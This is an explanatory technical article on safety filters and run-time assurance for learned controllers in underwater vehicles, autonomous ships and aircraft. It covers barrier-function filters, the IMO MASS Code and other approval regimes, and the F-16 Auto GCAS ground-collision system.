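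Suppose the vehicle is heading straight for an obstacle at 0.5 m/s, with a margin of 0.4 m. If k₁ is 3 and k₂ is 2, it must decelerate at 0.7 m/s² or more. With the BlueROV2's parameters, drag alone slows it at 2.1 m/s², so the program allows up to 28 N of forward thrust. But if the model contains twice the true quadratic drag (the part that grows with the square of the speed), the predicted deceleration from drag is 3.9 m/s² and the program allows 63 N, which is enough to speed the vehicle up towards the obstacle. A correction of α = −1.8 m/s² brings the limit back to 28 N.

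Li and colleagues tested two kinds of model error with a single obstacle. In the first test, the model had twice the true quadratic drag and a mass error of 7 kg, about half the vehicle's mass. In the second, it had about half the true mass and half the true quadratic drag. They then ran tests with several obstacles and with a moving one. A negative margin in the table means that the vehicle came closer than the safe distance. That distance includes a buffer, so the vehicle did not necessarily collide with the obstacle.

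| Test | Smallest margin, uncorrected (m) | Smallest margin, corrected (m) | Largest tracking error, uncorrected (m) | Largest tracking error, corrected (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle, drag too high in the model | −0.146 | 0.001 | 2.90 | 1.39 |
| One obstacle, mass and drag too low | 0.82 | 0.29 | 4.58 | 3.42 |
| Several obstacles | −0.154 | 0.289 | 7.59 | 2.84 |
| Moving obstacle | −0.169 | 0.023 | 3.22 | 2.15 |

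The correction kept the vehicle outside the safe distance in all four tests. In the second, where the wrong model made the vehicle too cautious, the correction also let it pass closer to the obstacle and stay nearer its target. The table understates the difference the correction made in some cases, because Li and colleagues made the failed tests easier to get comparable figures. For example, they shrank the obstacle in the first test after the uncorrected vehicle had collided with it. The article gives the corrected vehicle's time with several obstacles as 25.3 s in the text and 21.9 s in the table, but both are shorter than the uncorrected vehicle's time.

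Two other controllers with barrier functions also did badly in the first test. One of them plans several steps ahead, as the filter for the model ship Cybership II does. Li and colleagues point out that the effect of a wrong model grows with the number of steps.

These results are good evidence that a learned correction helps when mass and drag are wrong, but they come only from simulation, and they are not a guarantee because nothing limits the error that remains after the correction. In the example, if the network supplied −1.0 m/s² instead of −1.8, the program would allow 44 N and the vehicle would still speed up slightly. If engineers could prove that the remaining error never exceeds 0.8 m/s², the program could subtract that too, and the limit would return to about 28 N. The 1 mm margin in the first test would also offer little protection with a real sonar, and Li and colleagues describe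 no sensor noise.

They describe no currents either, and a current would be hard for this network to detect. Its inputs are the positions and velocities of the vehicle and the target, and the size and location of the obstacle. Suppose a current carries the vehicle in the example towards the obstacle at 0.2 m/s. Its speed over the seabed is still 0.5 m/s, but its speed through the water is only 0.3 m/s, so drag slows it by just 0.85 m/s². The most thrust it can safely use falls from 28 N to 3 N. If the vehicle measures its velocity relative to the seabed, the network receives the same inputs as in still water and outputs the same correction.

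Another way to handle model error is to check during the mission whether the proof's assumptions still hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) does this for a simulated vehicle that follows a pipeline with a learned controller. The controller is safe if two assumptions hold, and software monitors estimate how likely they are to hold. In the tests, a fin had a 33% chance of sticking, which would limit the vehicle's turns and violate one of the assumptions. A low estimate could trigger a fallback before the vehicle gets too close to the pipe, provided the fallback still works with a stuck fin.

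### Obstacles outside the sonar's view

An accurate model of motion is little help if the vehicle hasn't detected an obstacle. Mane and colleagues' simulated vehicle looks for a gap about 27° wide, made up of 150 neighbouring sonar beams with no strong echo. If there is none, it checks whether the obstacle ends on the left or the right. If it still finds no way past, it tilts the sonar to look for a route above or below.

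The vehicle also stores the positions of obstacles it has recently detected, and a barrier function uses them to limit its speed and turning. Without this memory, a vehicle that turned away from a pillar could turn back into it once the pillar left the sonar's view. Mane and colleagues tested the system in simulation and with real hardware connected to a simulated vehicle. They wrote the steering rules by hand, but the same filter could supervise a learned controller.

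An obstacle's stored position becomes less reliable as the vehicle's estimate of its own position drifts. If the drift is up to 2 cm/s, an obstacle the sonar last detected 30 s ago could be 60 cm from its stored position. The safety margin therefore has to grow with the age of the measurement, and faster if the obstacle can move.

Learned controllers can also fail on obstacles they have never encountered. In simulations reported in *Towards End to End Motion Planning and Execution for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026), a controller reached 12 of 20 goals behind a cube but only 2 of 20 behind a cylinder. It avoided obstacles well only when it had trained on similar ones. A distance constraint would not require recognising an obstacle's shape, but it would still require a sonar echo from the obstacle.

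Many studies build safety only into the training. Liu, Huang and Zhao (2024), in *Research on obstacle avoidance of underactuated autonomous underwater vehicle*, trained a controller on recorded manoeuvres with a reward that encouraged it to avoid obstacles. It coped with some simulated currents. *Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025) uses a barrier function with a 1 m threshold to train a network that estimates how safe each action is. That estimate can be wrong, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that enforcing a barrier condition at every step would. In *Unified Planning-Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), the software ends a simulated run when the vehicle collides or is about to, which is not possible at sea.

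### Tests in pools, harbours and the sea

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an in-water trial of a learning controller whose actions were subject to a formal constraint. Engineers have tested learned controllers in the water without such a constraint.

In *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025) tested a learned controller on a BlueROV2 in a harbour in Marseille. The obstacles existed only in a computer model of the site, so the robot could not hit them. The robot had a cable to the surface and an acoustic positioning system accurate to less than a metre. It followed paths broadly similar to those in simulation. The trial is evidence that the controller can steer a real robot, but it didn't test obstacle detection or operation without an operator.

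In 100 simulated runs with ten obstacles, the same controller reached its goal 55 times, collided 17 times and left the permitted area 28 times. A conventional planner collided 76 times, although it rejected any step that would end too close to an obstacle. One likely reason is that it did not check whether a safe step would be available afterwards. A filter based on a safe set would make that check. Mari and colleagues list safe reinforcement learning as future work.

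The best evidence on model error comes from *CORL-AUV* (2026), in which Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues trained controllers for a 26 kg vehicle with three models of drag. The most detailed model approximated computer simulations of water flowing around the hull. In a calm bay in the US Virgin Islands, the controller trained with that model had a 19% lower median tracking error and used 31% less control effort than one trained with a simple box-shaped model.

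In a test tank, they then added 0.9 kg to the vehicle's stern, which increased its mass by 3.5% and changed its balance. All three controllers had trained with random variations chosen to cover this load, but only the one with the detailed drag model still worked, completing the course in all five trials. The other two did not reach a single waypoint, although simulation had suggested that one of them would succeed.

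A safety filter would have to allow for similar errors. Even the detailed model had an average force error of 8.3 N compared with more complete flow calculations. For a 26 kg vehicle, ignoring added mass, this corresponds to an acceleration error of about 0.3 m/s², six times the deceleration in the seabed example. The error was 4.6 N at lower speeds, so moving slowly helps, but a guarantee requires a limit on the largest error, not the average.

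*Navigation in the Presence of Obstacles for an Agile Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2019) describes testing the Aqua2 robot in a pool, where it swam between real obstacles at 0.4 m/s with a planned clearance of at least 0.6 m. The robot used a conventional planner, not a learned controller.

| Work | Setting | Learned part | Formal constraint | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulation only | Corrections to the constraints | Yes, but no limit on the learned error | Simulated |
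| Mane and colleagues | Simulation, some with real hardware | None | Yes | Simulated |
| Mari and colleagues | Simulation and harbour | Steering | No | Virtual |
| Roche and colleagues | Tank and sea | Thruster commands | No | None on the measured course |
| *Navigation in the Presence of Obstacles* | Pool | None | No | Real |

### Large uncrewed submarines

The research vehicles in these trials are small enough for a few people to lift. The US Navy's Orca, built by Boeing, is about 26 m long with its payload section, and Australia is buying a large uncrewed submarine called Ghost Shark from the defence company Anduril. These larger vehicles are meant to travel long distances without a support ship nearby.

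Large vehicles generally slow down less quickly than small ones. If a submarine could slow its descent at only 0.01 m/s², it would need 50 m to stop from 1 m/s, five times as much as the vehicle in the seabed example. Orca also recharges its batteries with a diesel generator, which needs air, so it has to surface regularly. Surfacing is therefore part of its normal operation as well as a possible fallback, and its software has to deal with shipping and the risk of detection each time.

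Public descriptions of these submarines mostly cover size, range, payload and cost. Navies normally keep exact depth limits, sensor performance and trial failures secret. Neither navy appears to have published the constraints that its vehicle's software enforces, what the vehicle does when it can't surface, or whether a learned controller ever steers it. The tests on small robots therefore provide little evidence about how safe the large submarines are.

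## Approval of autonomous ships and underwater vehicles

A merchant ship needs safety certificates from its *flag state*, the country that registers it, before it can trade internationally. The rules behind those certificates assume a crew on board. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. Since 1 July 2026, the Code has given flag states a common framework for ships on which software or remote operators replace some or all of the crew. It is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" where a binding IMO text would use "shall".

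The Code has no provisions on machine learning and does not require a formal action constraint, although IMO (2026) announced it as support for "AI-enabled" ships. As with cars, the builder of a ship with a safety filter would have to present the proof about the filter as evidence that the ship meets more general requirements.

### Which ships the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by Chapter I of SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea. Broadly, these are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages. To be covered by the Code, a ship must also have autonomous or remotely operated functions for which its flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. The Code also covers the onshore centres from which people operate these ships. It excludes warships, other government ships on non-commercial service, and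 high-speed cargo craft. It does not cover passenger ships or underwater vehicles either. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships "as far as practicable".

The Code applies function by function, so it could cover a container ship with engineers on board and a learned navigation system on the bridge. A human master remains responsible at all times and may work from shore only if nobody is on board. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026), by a vice-president of ABS, an American company that checks ships against technical rules, describes a similar change of emphasis in the industry, from fully unmanned ships towards supervised ones.

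The standard for approval is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". The Code gives no collision rate for this standard, and service experience alone could hardly show that a ship meets one. Suppose conventional ships of the same type have one serious collision per 500 years of service (an invented figure). By the 3/n rule, showing that the new ship is no worse would take 1,500 years of service without a serious collision, or 150 years for a fleet of ten.

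### From a design to a certificate

The approval process has five steps, which may overlap:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The company seeking approval describes the ship, its intended use and its supervision in a document called the *concept of operations*. It also submits a first risk assessment.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** The company adds a detailed risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and software, a list of departures from existing rules, and a test plan.
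3. **Testing.** The company carries out the plan and reports the results.
4. **Final approval.** The flag state checks that the evidence matches the plan.
5. **Operation.** Surveyors inspect the ship regularly, and significant changes reopen parts of the assessment.

Once the company has tested the individual systems, the flag state may issue a provisional certificate for sea trials in a stated area and period. Under the Code, simulation is recommended before these trials but "should not replace full-scale testing". The evidence for Krasowski and Althoff's collision-rule filter comes entirely from simulation, so it would not be enough.

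The test plan should cover inputs that are incorrect or unexpected, including in their order or timing. For a learned navigation system, these could include a radar track that jumps sideways or two ships that merge into one echo. Engineers could avoid the danger of staging near-collisions with real ships by feeding simulated ships into the software of a real ship at sea, much as the Marseille harbour trial used virtual obstacles.

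Software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require another survey. Retraining the learned controller would leave the filter's proof valid, as it would for a car. The company would still have to test the retrained controller with the filter, because controllers trained without Krasowski and Althoff's filter often failed to reach their goal once it was added.

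### Operational envelope and fallback states

Each autonomous system on the ship has its own operational design domain. The ship as a whole has an *operational envelope*, which describes what the ship can do and under what conditions, including waters, weather, traffic and how work is divided between people and software. The envelope also covers foreseeable faults, so a fault in one system doesn't necessarily take the ship outside it.

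The table applies the Code's terms to an invented ship with two radars.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | Both radars work |
| Degraded state | A system has left its design domain, but the ship can continue within its envelope | One radar fails, and the ship slows down |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a state prepared in advance | The second radar fails, and the ship holds position away from traffic |
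| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | The ship continues at speed without radar |
| Contingency plan | The response when the ship has gone beyond its fallback states | The engine fails too, and the operator calls for tugs |

The Code's use of "fallback state" is not entirely consistent. Paragraph 9.6.2 applies the term to a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state.

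The envelope of a ship with Krasowski and Althoff's filter would have to exclude most encounters with several ships, because the filter's proof covers only one other ship. The Code's annex suggests limiting the number of ships within six nautical miles. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close that distance in 12 minutes. In that time, the navigation system has to detect that the limit has been exceeded, and either a person has to take over or the ship has to reach a fallback state.

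Stopping is also a less reliable fallback for a ship than for a car. In a current of 0.5 m/s, a stopped ship 3 km from shallow water could drift aground in 100 minutes. The Code therefore provides for anchors that software or a remote operator can release in a fallback state.

Designers should assess the risk of each fallback state and show that entering it doesn't make the situation worse. If the risk is high enough, more than one independent fallback should be available at all times. The prepared response should avoid harm both while entering the state and while recovering from it. This requirement would cover a failure like the one in San Francisco, where the Cruise car injured someone while moving to its stopping place.

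### Independent layers of protection

Paragraph 7.9 of IMO's Code covers failures that affect several systems at once. Protection should consist mainly of independent layers, including fallback states, and the number of layers should be proportional to the risk. Designers should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that could disable more than one system.

A filter counts as a separate layer only if it can still work when the learned controller fails. Suppose the controller chooses a dangerous manoeuvre in one encounter in 1,000, and the filter misses one dangerous manoeuvre in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous manoeuvre gets through once in a million encounters.

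But suppose both use the same tracking software, which misses the other ship in one encounter in 10,000. In those encounters the controller stays on its collision course, and the filter doesn't intervene because its data is missing the same ship. Dangerous manoeuvres now get through about 100 times as often, even though the filter's proof is still correct. Giving the filter its own source of positions would help. This could be AIS, which ships use to broadcast their position, but many small boats don't carry it.

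### Applying the Code to a filter based on the collision rules

The table takes a learned navigation system with a filter like Krasowski and Althoff's through the main provisions.

| Provision | What the proof answers | What needs simulation or sea trials | What the flag state decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope (8.3) | Which assumptions must hold | Whether the ship detects in time that one is about to fail | How wide an envelope to certify |
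| Fallback (8.4) | That emergency steering starts when the formula requires it | Whether the manoeuvre works in wind, current and traffic | How much risk is tolerable |
| Independent layers (7.9) | Nothing about shared failures | Faults in shared sensors, power and computers | How many layers the risk requires |
| Software (chapter 10) | Which rule removed a manoeuvre | How the network chooses among the remaining ones | How much explanation is enough |
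| Collision and grounding (16.4.3) | That manoeuvres satisfy the formulas with one other ship in open water | Several ships, shallow water and crews that break the rules | Whether the formulas are an acceptable interpretation of COLREG |
| Override (16.5) | Nothing | How quickly an operator can take over | Which arrangements to accept |

Under paragraph 16.4.3, the navigation system should be able to act in accordance with COLREG to prevent collisions, groundings and *allisions*, in which a ship hits a stationary object. It should act in good time, within safe operating limits and based on a risk assessment. Its action should not create another situation with intolerable risk. Krasowski and Althoff's filter could fail this last condition by turning a vessel away from one ship towards another, or towards a sandbank.

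The flag state also has to decide whether the numbers in the formulas are acceptable. If flag states decide differently, two approved ships could respond unsafely to each other. Suppose one ship's filter recognises a collision risk only four minutes before a possible collision, while another ship's software starts to manoeuvre at five minutes if the first has not given way. When the first ship has to give way, the second always acts before it, and the first may then turn in a way that undoes the second's manoeuvre. Each ship could still pass its own tests, because they would probably assume that the other ship holds its course.

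Chapter 10 sets out eight principles for software: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and freedom from unintended bias. A filter fits several of these well because its operational design domain is explicit, an auditor can read its formulas, and it can log the reason for every rejected manoeuvre.

The learned controller is harder to approve because software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes", which on a plain reading includes the network's choice among permitted manoeuvres. According to the same paragraph, the aim is for the relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. One flag state could therefore accept good records of how engineers trained and tested the network, while another could require a reason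 for each turn, which few networks can supply reliably.

### When the master disagrees with the filter

Suppose the filter checks every command, including those from people, before it reaches the rudder and engine. The ship must give way to another vessel, and the filter permits only turns to starboard of at least 20°. The master sees fishing nets on that side and orders the ship to slow down instead. The filter rejects the order because slowing down is not one of the verified manoeuvres.

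This arrangement, in which a filter can refuse the master's order, conflicts with paragraph 16.5. That paragraph says that anyone with control of navigation should be able to override the system and take control immediately, by means that are simple and "independent of the systems that they control". The arrangement also conflicts with Chapter 8, which says that the master should have the means to intervene when necessary.

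The simplest solution is to let human commands bypass the filter, but its guarantee then ends when a person takes over. Critics can object that this removes the protection when it may be most useful, because people make mistakes when they take over suddenly. An intruder who gained access to the shore centre could also steer the ship without any check. The Code deals with intruders separately, through authenticated commands and a means of cutting off a compromised centre.

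Mistakes are harder to prevent, because an operator can take control quickly without understanding the situation. Under paragraph 8.7.4, operators should have ample time and enough information to understand it. Two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots come about 650 m closer every minute. If an operator needs two minutes to understand what is happening, an alert seven minutes before the closest approach leaves five minutes to act, while an alert three minutes before it leaves only one.

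A compromise is to keep the filter running in an advisory role. It checks the master's command and displays any warning, such as "this turn leads to a collision in four minutes", without delaying or changing the command. It also has to stop sending its own corrections, since the navigation system should coordinate with other systems to prevent conflicting commands. When the master returns control, the software must check that the filter can still find a permitted manoeuvre, because the proof does not cover states that someone else has steered the vessel into.

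Designers could instead let the filter block only human commands that would almost certainly cause a collision. That would stop the worst mistakes, but a false radar echo could make the filter block the right command, and paragraph 16.5 contains no exception for this design. The advisory version fits the Code better, but operators may ignore correct warnings, so trials should measure how often they do.

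### The road to binding rules

IMO expects to develop a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The mandatory code will draw on an *experience-building phase*, during which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice.

These dates may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption. The group ran out of time in May to discuss how the experience-building phase should work.

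The committee plans to take this up at its next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026), so there is no result as of early December. The working group's draft tasks include a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. If the template covered filter interventions, human overrides and entries into fallback states, flag states could compare how often each happens on different ships. They could also look for encounters in which two ships followed incompatible versions of the collision rules.

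Until the mandatory code is in force, a certificate under the voluntary code gives a ship no general right to enter other countries' waters. In May, one state reminded the committee of its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

### Small craft under British rules

National rules govern many of the vessels outside the Code. In Britain, the Workboat Code Edition 3 covers small commercial craft, and its Annex 2 deals with *remotely operated unmanned vessels*. Haynes Boone's *Maritime autonomous surface ships consultation for new MCA workboat regulations* describes the draft annex, which covered checks before departure, fire, distress, navigation, remote control and safety management. The annex supplements the rest of the Workboat Code, according to the consultation response from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA). Craft that will sometimes carry people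 go through a separate procedure.

The route to approval depends on length, according to British Marine's *MCA issues new guidance for small remotely operated uncrewed vessels*:

| Length | Route |
|---|---|
| Under 2.5 m | General exemption from certification |
| 2.5 m to under 4.5 m | General exemption, if the craft meets certain conditions |
| Larger workboats | Certification under the Workboat Code, with requests to accept equivalent arrangements |

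For the middle group, the owner declares that the craft meets the conditions. MCA's *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1* excludes any craft "capable of operating at speeds exceeding 6 knots". On a literal reading, this would exclude a boat whose motor could drive it faster, even if a safety filter were proven to keep it below 6 knots. The agency can inspect exempt craft and stop any that seriously endanger others, but nobody has to examine their control software beforehand.

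These rules assume that a person operates the craft from elsewhere. *MGN 703* explains that, under the Workboat Code, remote operators must meet the same training and certification requirements as crews on board. The rules suit a boat whose learned controller works under constant supervision, but it is less clear how they apply to a boat that chooses its own course for days without contact.

The Society of Maritime Industries, a British trade association, complains that software assurance and certification for autonomous decision-making systems are inconsistent and considers the 4.5 m limit too low. Its members report that full certification has made some small survey craft commercially unviable, and that some companies have moved their trials abroad. Length is a crude measure of risk, since a slow 6 m boat on a closed lake endangers fewer people than a 4 m boat in a busy harbour.

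### Classification rules for uncrewed and underwater craft

Owners can also turn to a *classification society*, a body such as ABS or DNV that publishes technical rules and surveys vessels against them. Flag states often authorise these societies to issue certificates, and the MASS Code also allows this. Lloyd's Register published a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017, DNV a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2018, and ABS a guide to autonomous and remote-control functions in 2021. DNV's 2023 guidance on assuring AI-enabled systems is for industry in general.

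Some classification societies certify software separately from the vessel. The Indian Register of Shipping certified collision-avoidance software from Accurate, a Pune company that has since unveiled a workboat equipped with it (The Maritime Executive, *Autonomy Firm Accurate Unveils Workboat With Collision Avoidance Software*). A filter would need more than such a certificate, because its list of safe turns depends on how quickly the vessel turns and slows down. The builder would have to check the motion model again for every new hull.

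Germanischer Lloyd, which later became part of DNV, published rules for uncrewed submersibles, both remotely operated and autonomous, in 2009. Such rules concentrate on hardware, such as the pressure hull and electrical systems, but they can still supply a limit for the filter. If a classification society certifies the hull to 300 m, the vehicle in the seabed example, descending at 1 m/s and slowing by 0.05 m/s², has to start braking by 290 m, or earlier to allow for sensor error. The hull certificate is not evidence that the software will brake in time.

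Classification is often optional for small research vehicles. A foreign research team normally needs the coastal state's consent to work in its waters, but this covers the research project, not the vehicle's controller.

### Naval safety cases

Navies usually approve their own vessels. In Britain, Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to produce a safety case for military systems. The American armed forces use MIL-STD-882E, a system-safety standard from 2012 that grades software by how much control it has and how severe an accident could be. Three of its categories matter most for a learned controller:

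- The software is *autonomous* if nothing can detect a dangerous command and intervene in time.
- It is *semi-autonomous* if independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene.
- It is *redundant fault tolerant* if something else must complete each command, and independent protection exists for every hazardous condition.

If an accident could be catastrophic, the first two categories require the strictest treatment, including code analysis and in-depth safety testing. The third category is one level lower and omits the code analysis, which would reveal little about a neural network. A filter that every command must pass through could therefore make a learned controller easier to approve, provided the navy accepts that the filter covers every hazardous condition. This would be hard to show if the filter used the same sonar as the controller.

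A naval safety case must also address fallbacks that conflict with the mission, such as surfacing where an enemy could detect the submarine. Navies normally keep their safety cases secret, so outsiders can seldom see how they have resolved these conflicts.

As of early December 2026, no maritime authority, classification society or navy appears to have published a dedicated approval regime for vessels steered by learned controllers. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024, but it covers military AI in general. Anyone who wants to put a learned controller in charge of a ship or submarine must therefore agree with the approving body, case by case, on what evidence is enough.

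## Aircraft: automatic recovery and collision avoidance

Some aircraft have flown for years with software that can override the pilot. US Air Force F-16s have carried the *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS) since late 2014. It takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back. The untrusted controller here is the pilot, but the same arrangement can supervise a neural network.

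Auto GCAS is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a distracted, disoriented or unconscious pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes, citing Air Force statistics. DefenceTalk reports that the Air Force's F-16s had 34 of these crashes between 1992 and 2004, resulting in 24 deaths.

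### When the system pulls up

The system repeats four steps throughout the flight:

1. It works out the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation and looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored digital map.
2. It reduces the terrain ahead to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points, as Air & Space Forces Magazine describes.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always the same on the F-16: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times normal weight.
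4. If that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain profile, the system flies the recovery and keeps control until the aircraft is clear.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain why the designers chose a fixed manoeuvre instead of having the computer work out the best one for each situation. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, it needs little computation, and pilots recognise it from their training.

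For an aircraft whose wings are already level and whose speed stays constant, the height lost in the pull-up is

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the dive angle and n is the pull in multiples of g, which is 5 in this case. As with braking distance, doubling the speed quadruples the height needed.

### The rescue of May 2016

In May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country was training in an F-16 over Arizona, with an instructor in a second F-16. The student passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates the flight to 5 May, while AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* gives 6 May. The table combines the account by Hobbs and colleagues with The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot*.

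| Altitude (ft) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17,000 | The student loses consciousness after pulling up to 8.4 g, and the aircraft starts to descend with its engine at full power |
| 12,500 | The instructor radios "two recover" ("two" is the student's aircraft) |
| 11,000 | The instructor calls again, just after a cockpit warning of "altitude, altitude" |
| 9,000 | The instructor calls a third time |
| 8,700 | Auto GCAS takes over, with the aircraft 55° nose down and 650 knots on the display |
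| About 4,400 | The aircraft reaches its lowest point, less than 3,000 ft above the ground |

The aircraft fell about 2,000 ft in the last two seconds before the takeover, which at a dive angle of 55° means it was flying at about 380 m/s. The display showed a lower speed because airspeed indicators read low in thin air. For that speed, the formula gives a height loss of 4,900 ft, plus about 1,000 ft for every second spent rolling level. The actual loss was smaller because the student woke up during the recovery and pulled harder than 5 g. If the same recovery had begun three seconds later, the aircraft would have hit the ground.

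AOPA quotes the student as telling the Air Force that the next memory was of "just waking up and hearing 'recover'". Jackman (2016) reports in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* that this was the system's fourth confirmed save.

### Lives saved and aircraft lost

Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Neither page is dated, so the totals may be higher now. Air Combat Command reports an estimate, made before the Air Force approved the software, that each dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft.

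Evidence is less precise on *nuisance activations*, in which the system takes over although the pilot has the situation under control. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* quotes Lyons, a researcher who studies pilots' trust in the system, as saying that it "does not interfere very often".

Auto GCAS did not prevent the loss of an F-16 in South Korea in May 2023. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, part of the electrical power failed 11 seconds after take-off, while the aircraft was in cloud. The instruments then showed a false horizon with no sign of a fault. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover and ejected at 710 ft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the failures spread to the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS itself in under 30 seconds. The recovery logic may have been sound, but it had no reliable information.

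Many aircraft still lack the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and then asked the US Air Force to speed up installation, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」*, 2026). Tests of the new flight software began after its release in July. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to start installing the system on two of its own jets.

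### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked their requirements, and collision avoidance was at the bottom. Hobbs and colleagues list examples of each:

| Priority | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | No recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery. |
| 2. Do not interfere | No recovery during landing. The pilot can choose the level of protection or turn the system off. |
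| 3. Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain plus a buffer, and stop as soon as the aircraft is clear. |

The order makes sense because the system protects nobody when it is off. In a study during its development, one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. A version that intervened earlier might therefore have prevented fewer crashes in service, even if it prevented more in theory.

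The designers therefore needed to know how late the automatic recovery should start. They measured *time available*, which is how long a recovery can be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived at the ground at many angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers used the pilots' choices and ratings to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

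This gives the system a window between 1.5 seconds and zero in which to act. In the Arizona dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to about 1,500 ft. But an aircraft descending at 5° and 250 m/s loses only 33 m of height in that time, so a 30 m error in the terrain map would use up nearly all of it. Pilots flying low can select a mode with smaller buffers, which causes fewer nuisance activations but gives less protection.

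Letting the pilot override a recovery also has a drawback. In early tests described by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, a push in the wrong direction for just 0.3 seconds lost hundreds of feet. The test team concluded that giving pilots total authority reduced protection. The system in service still has an override. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch, the familiar manoeuvre and the test pilots' knowledge that the system was 98% reliable all helped to win pilots' trust. Ho, Sadler and colleagues followed this up by interviewing operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017).

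### Run-time assurance and its timing

Auto GCAS is one example of run-time assurance. The general arrangement has four parts:

- An *untrusted controller* normally runs the vehicle. It may be a person, a neural network or any program too complex to verify.
- A *recovery controller* can bring the vehicle to safety and is usually simple enough to verify.
- A *monitor* checks whether the recovery would still work.
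- A *switch* hands control to the recovery controller when the monitor detects that time is running out.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*. They originally wanted to let engineers upgrade control software on a running system, with the old, proven version ready to take over if the new one malfunctioned. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog trace a separate line of work from fighter research in the 1980s, through Auto GCAS, to an industry standard for drones.

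The timing condition links the four parts. Like the filter in the braking example, the monitor has to look one step ahead:

clearance(x₊) ≥ m

x₊ is the worst state the aircraft could be in if the untrusted controller keeps control until the next check and the recovery then takes some time to start. The clearance is the smallest distance to the terrain along the recovery path from x₊, and m covers errors in the map, the position and the motion model. If the condition fails, the switch has to act immediately.

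Suppose an aircraft is descending at 300 m/s and needs 1,800 m to recover. The monitor runs every 0.1 s, the recovery takes 0.2 s to start, and the errors add up to 50 m. The switch must act at a height of at least 1,800 + 300 × 0.3 + 50 = 1,940 m. If the monitor ran only once a second, that height would rise to 2,210 m, and more of the takeovers would be unnecessary.

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its recovery may end in a circle that it can keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues show that the recovery controller does not have to be verified if the monitor checks each recovery path all the way to the circle. If the controller fails to find a new path, the aircraft follows the last path that passed the check, just as the robot in the first section followed its stored stopping manoeuvre.

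Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that, like the supervisor on the Nashville car, adjust commands gradually instead of switching. These filters avoid abrupt takeovers but need more computing power, which older aircraft may lack.

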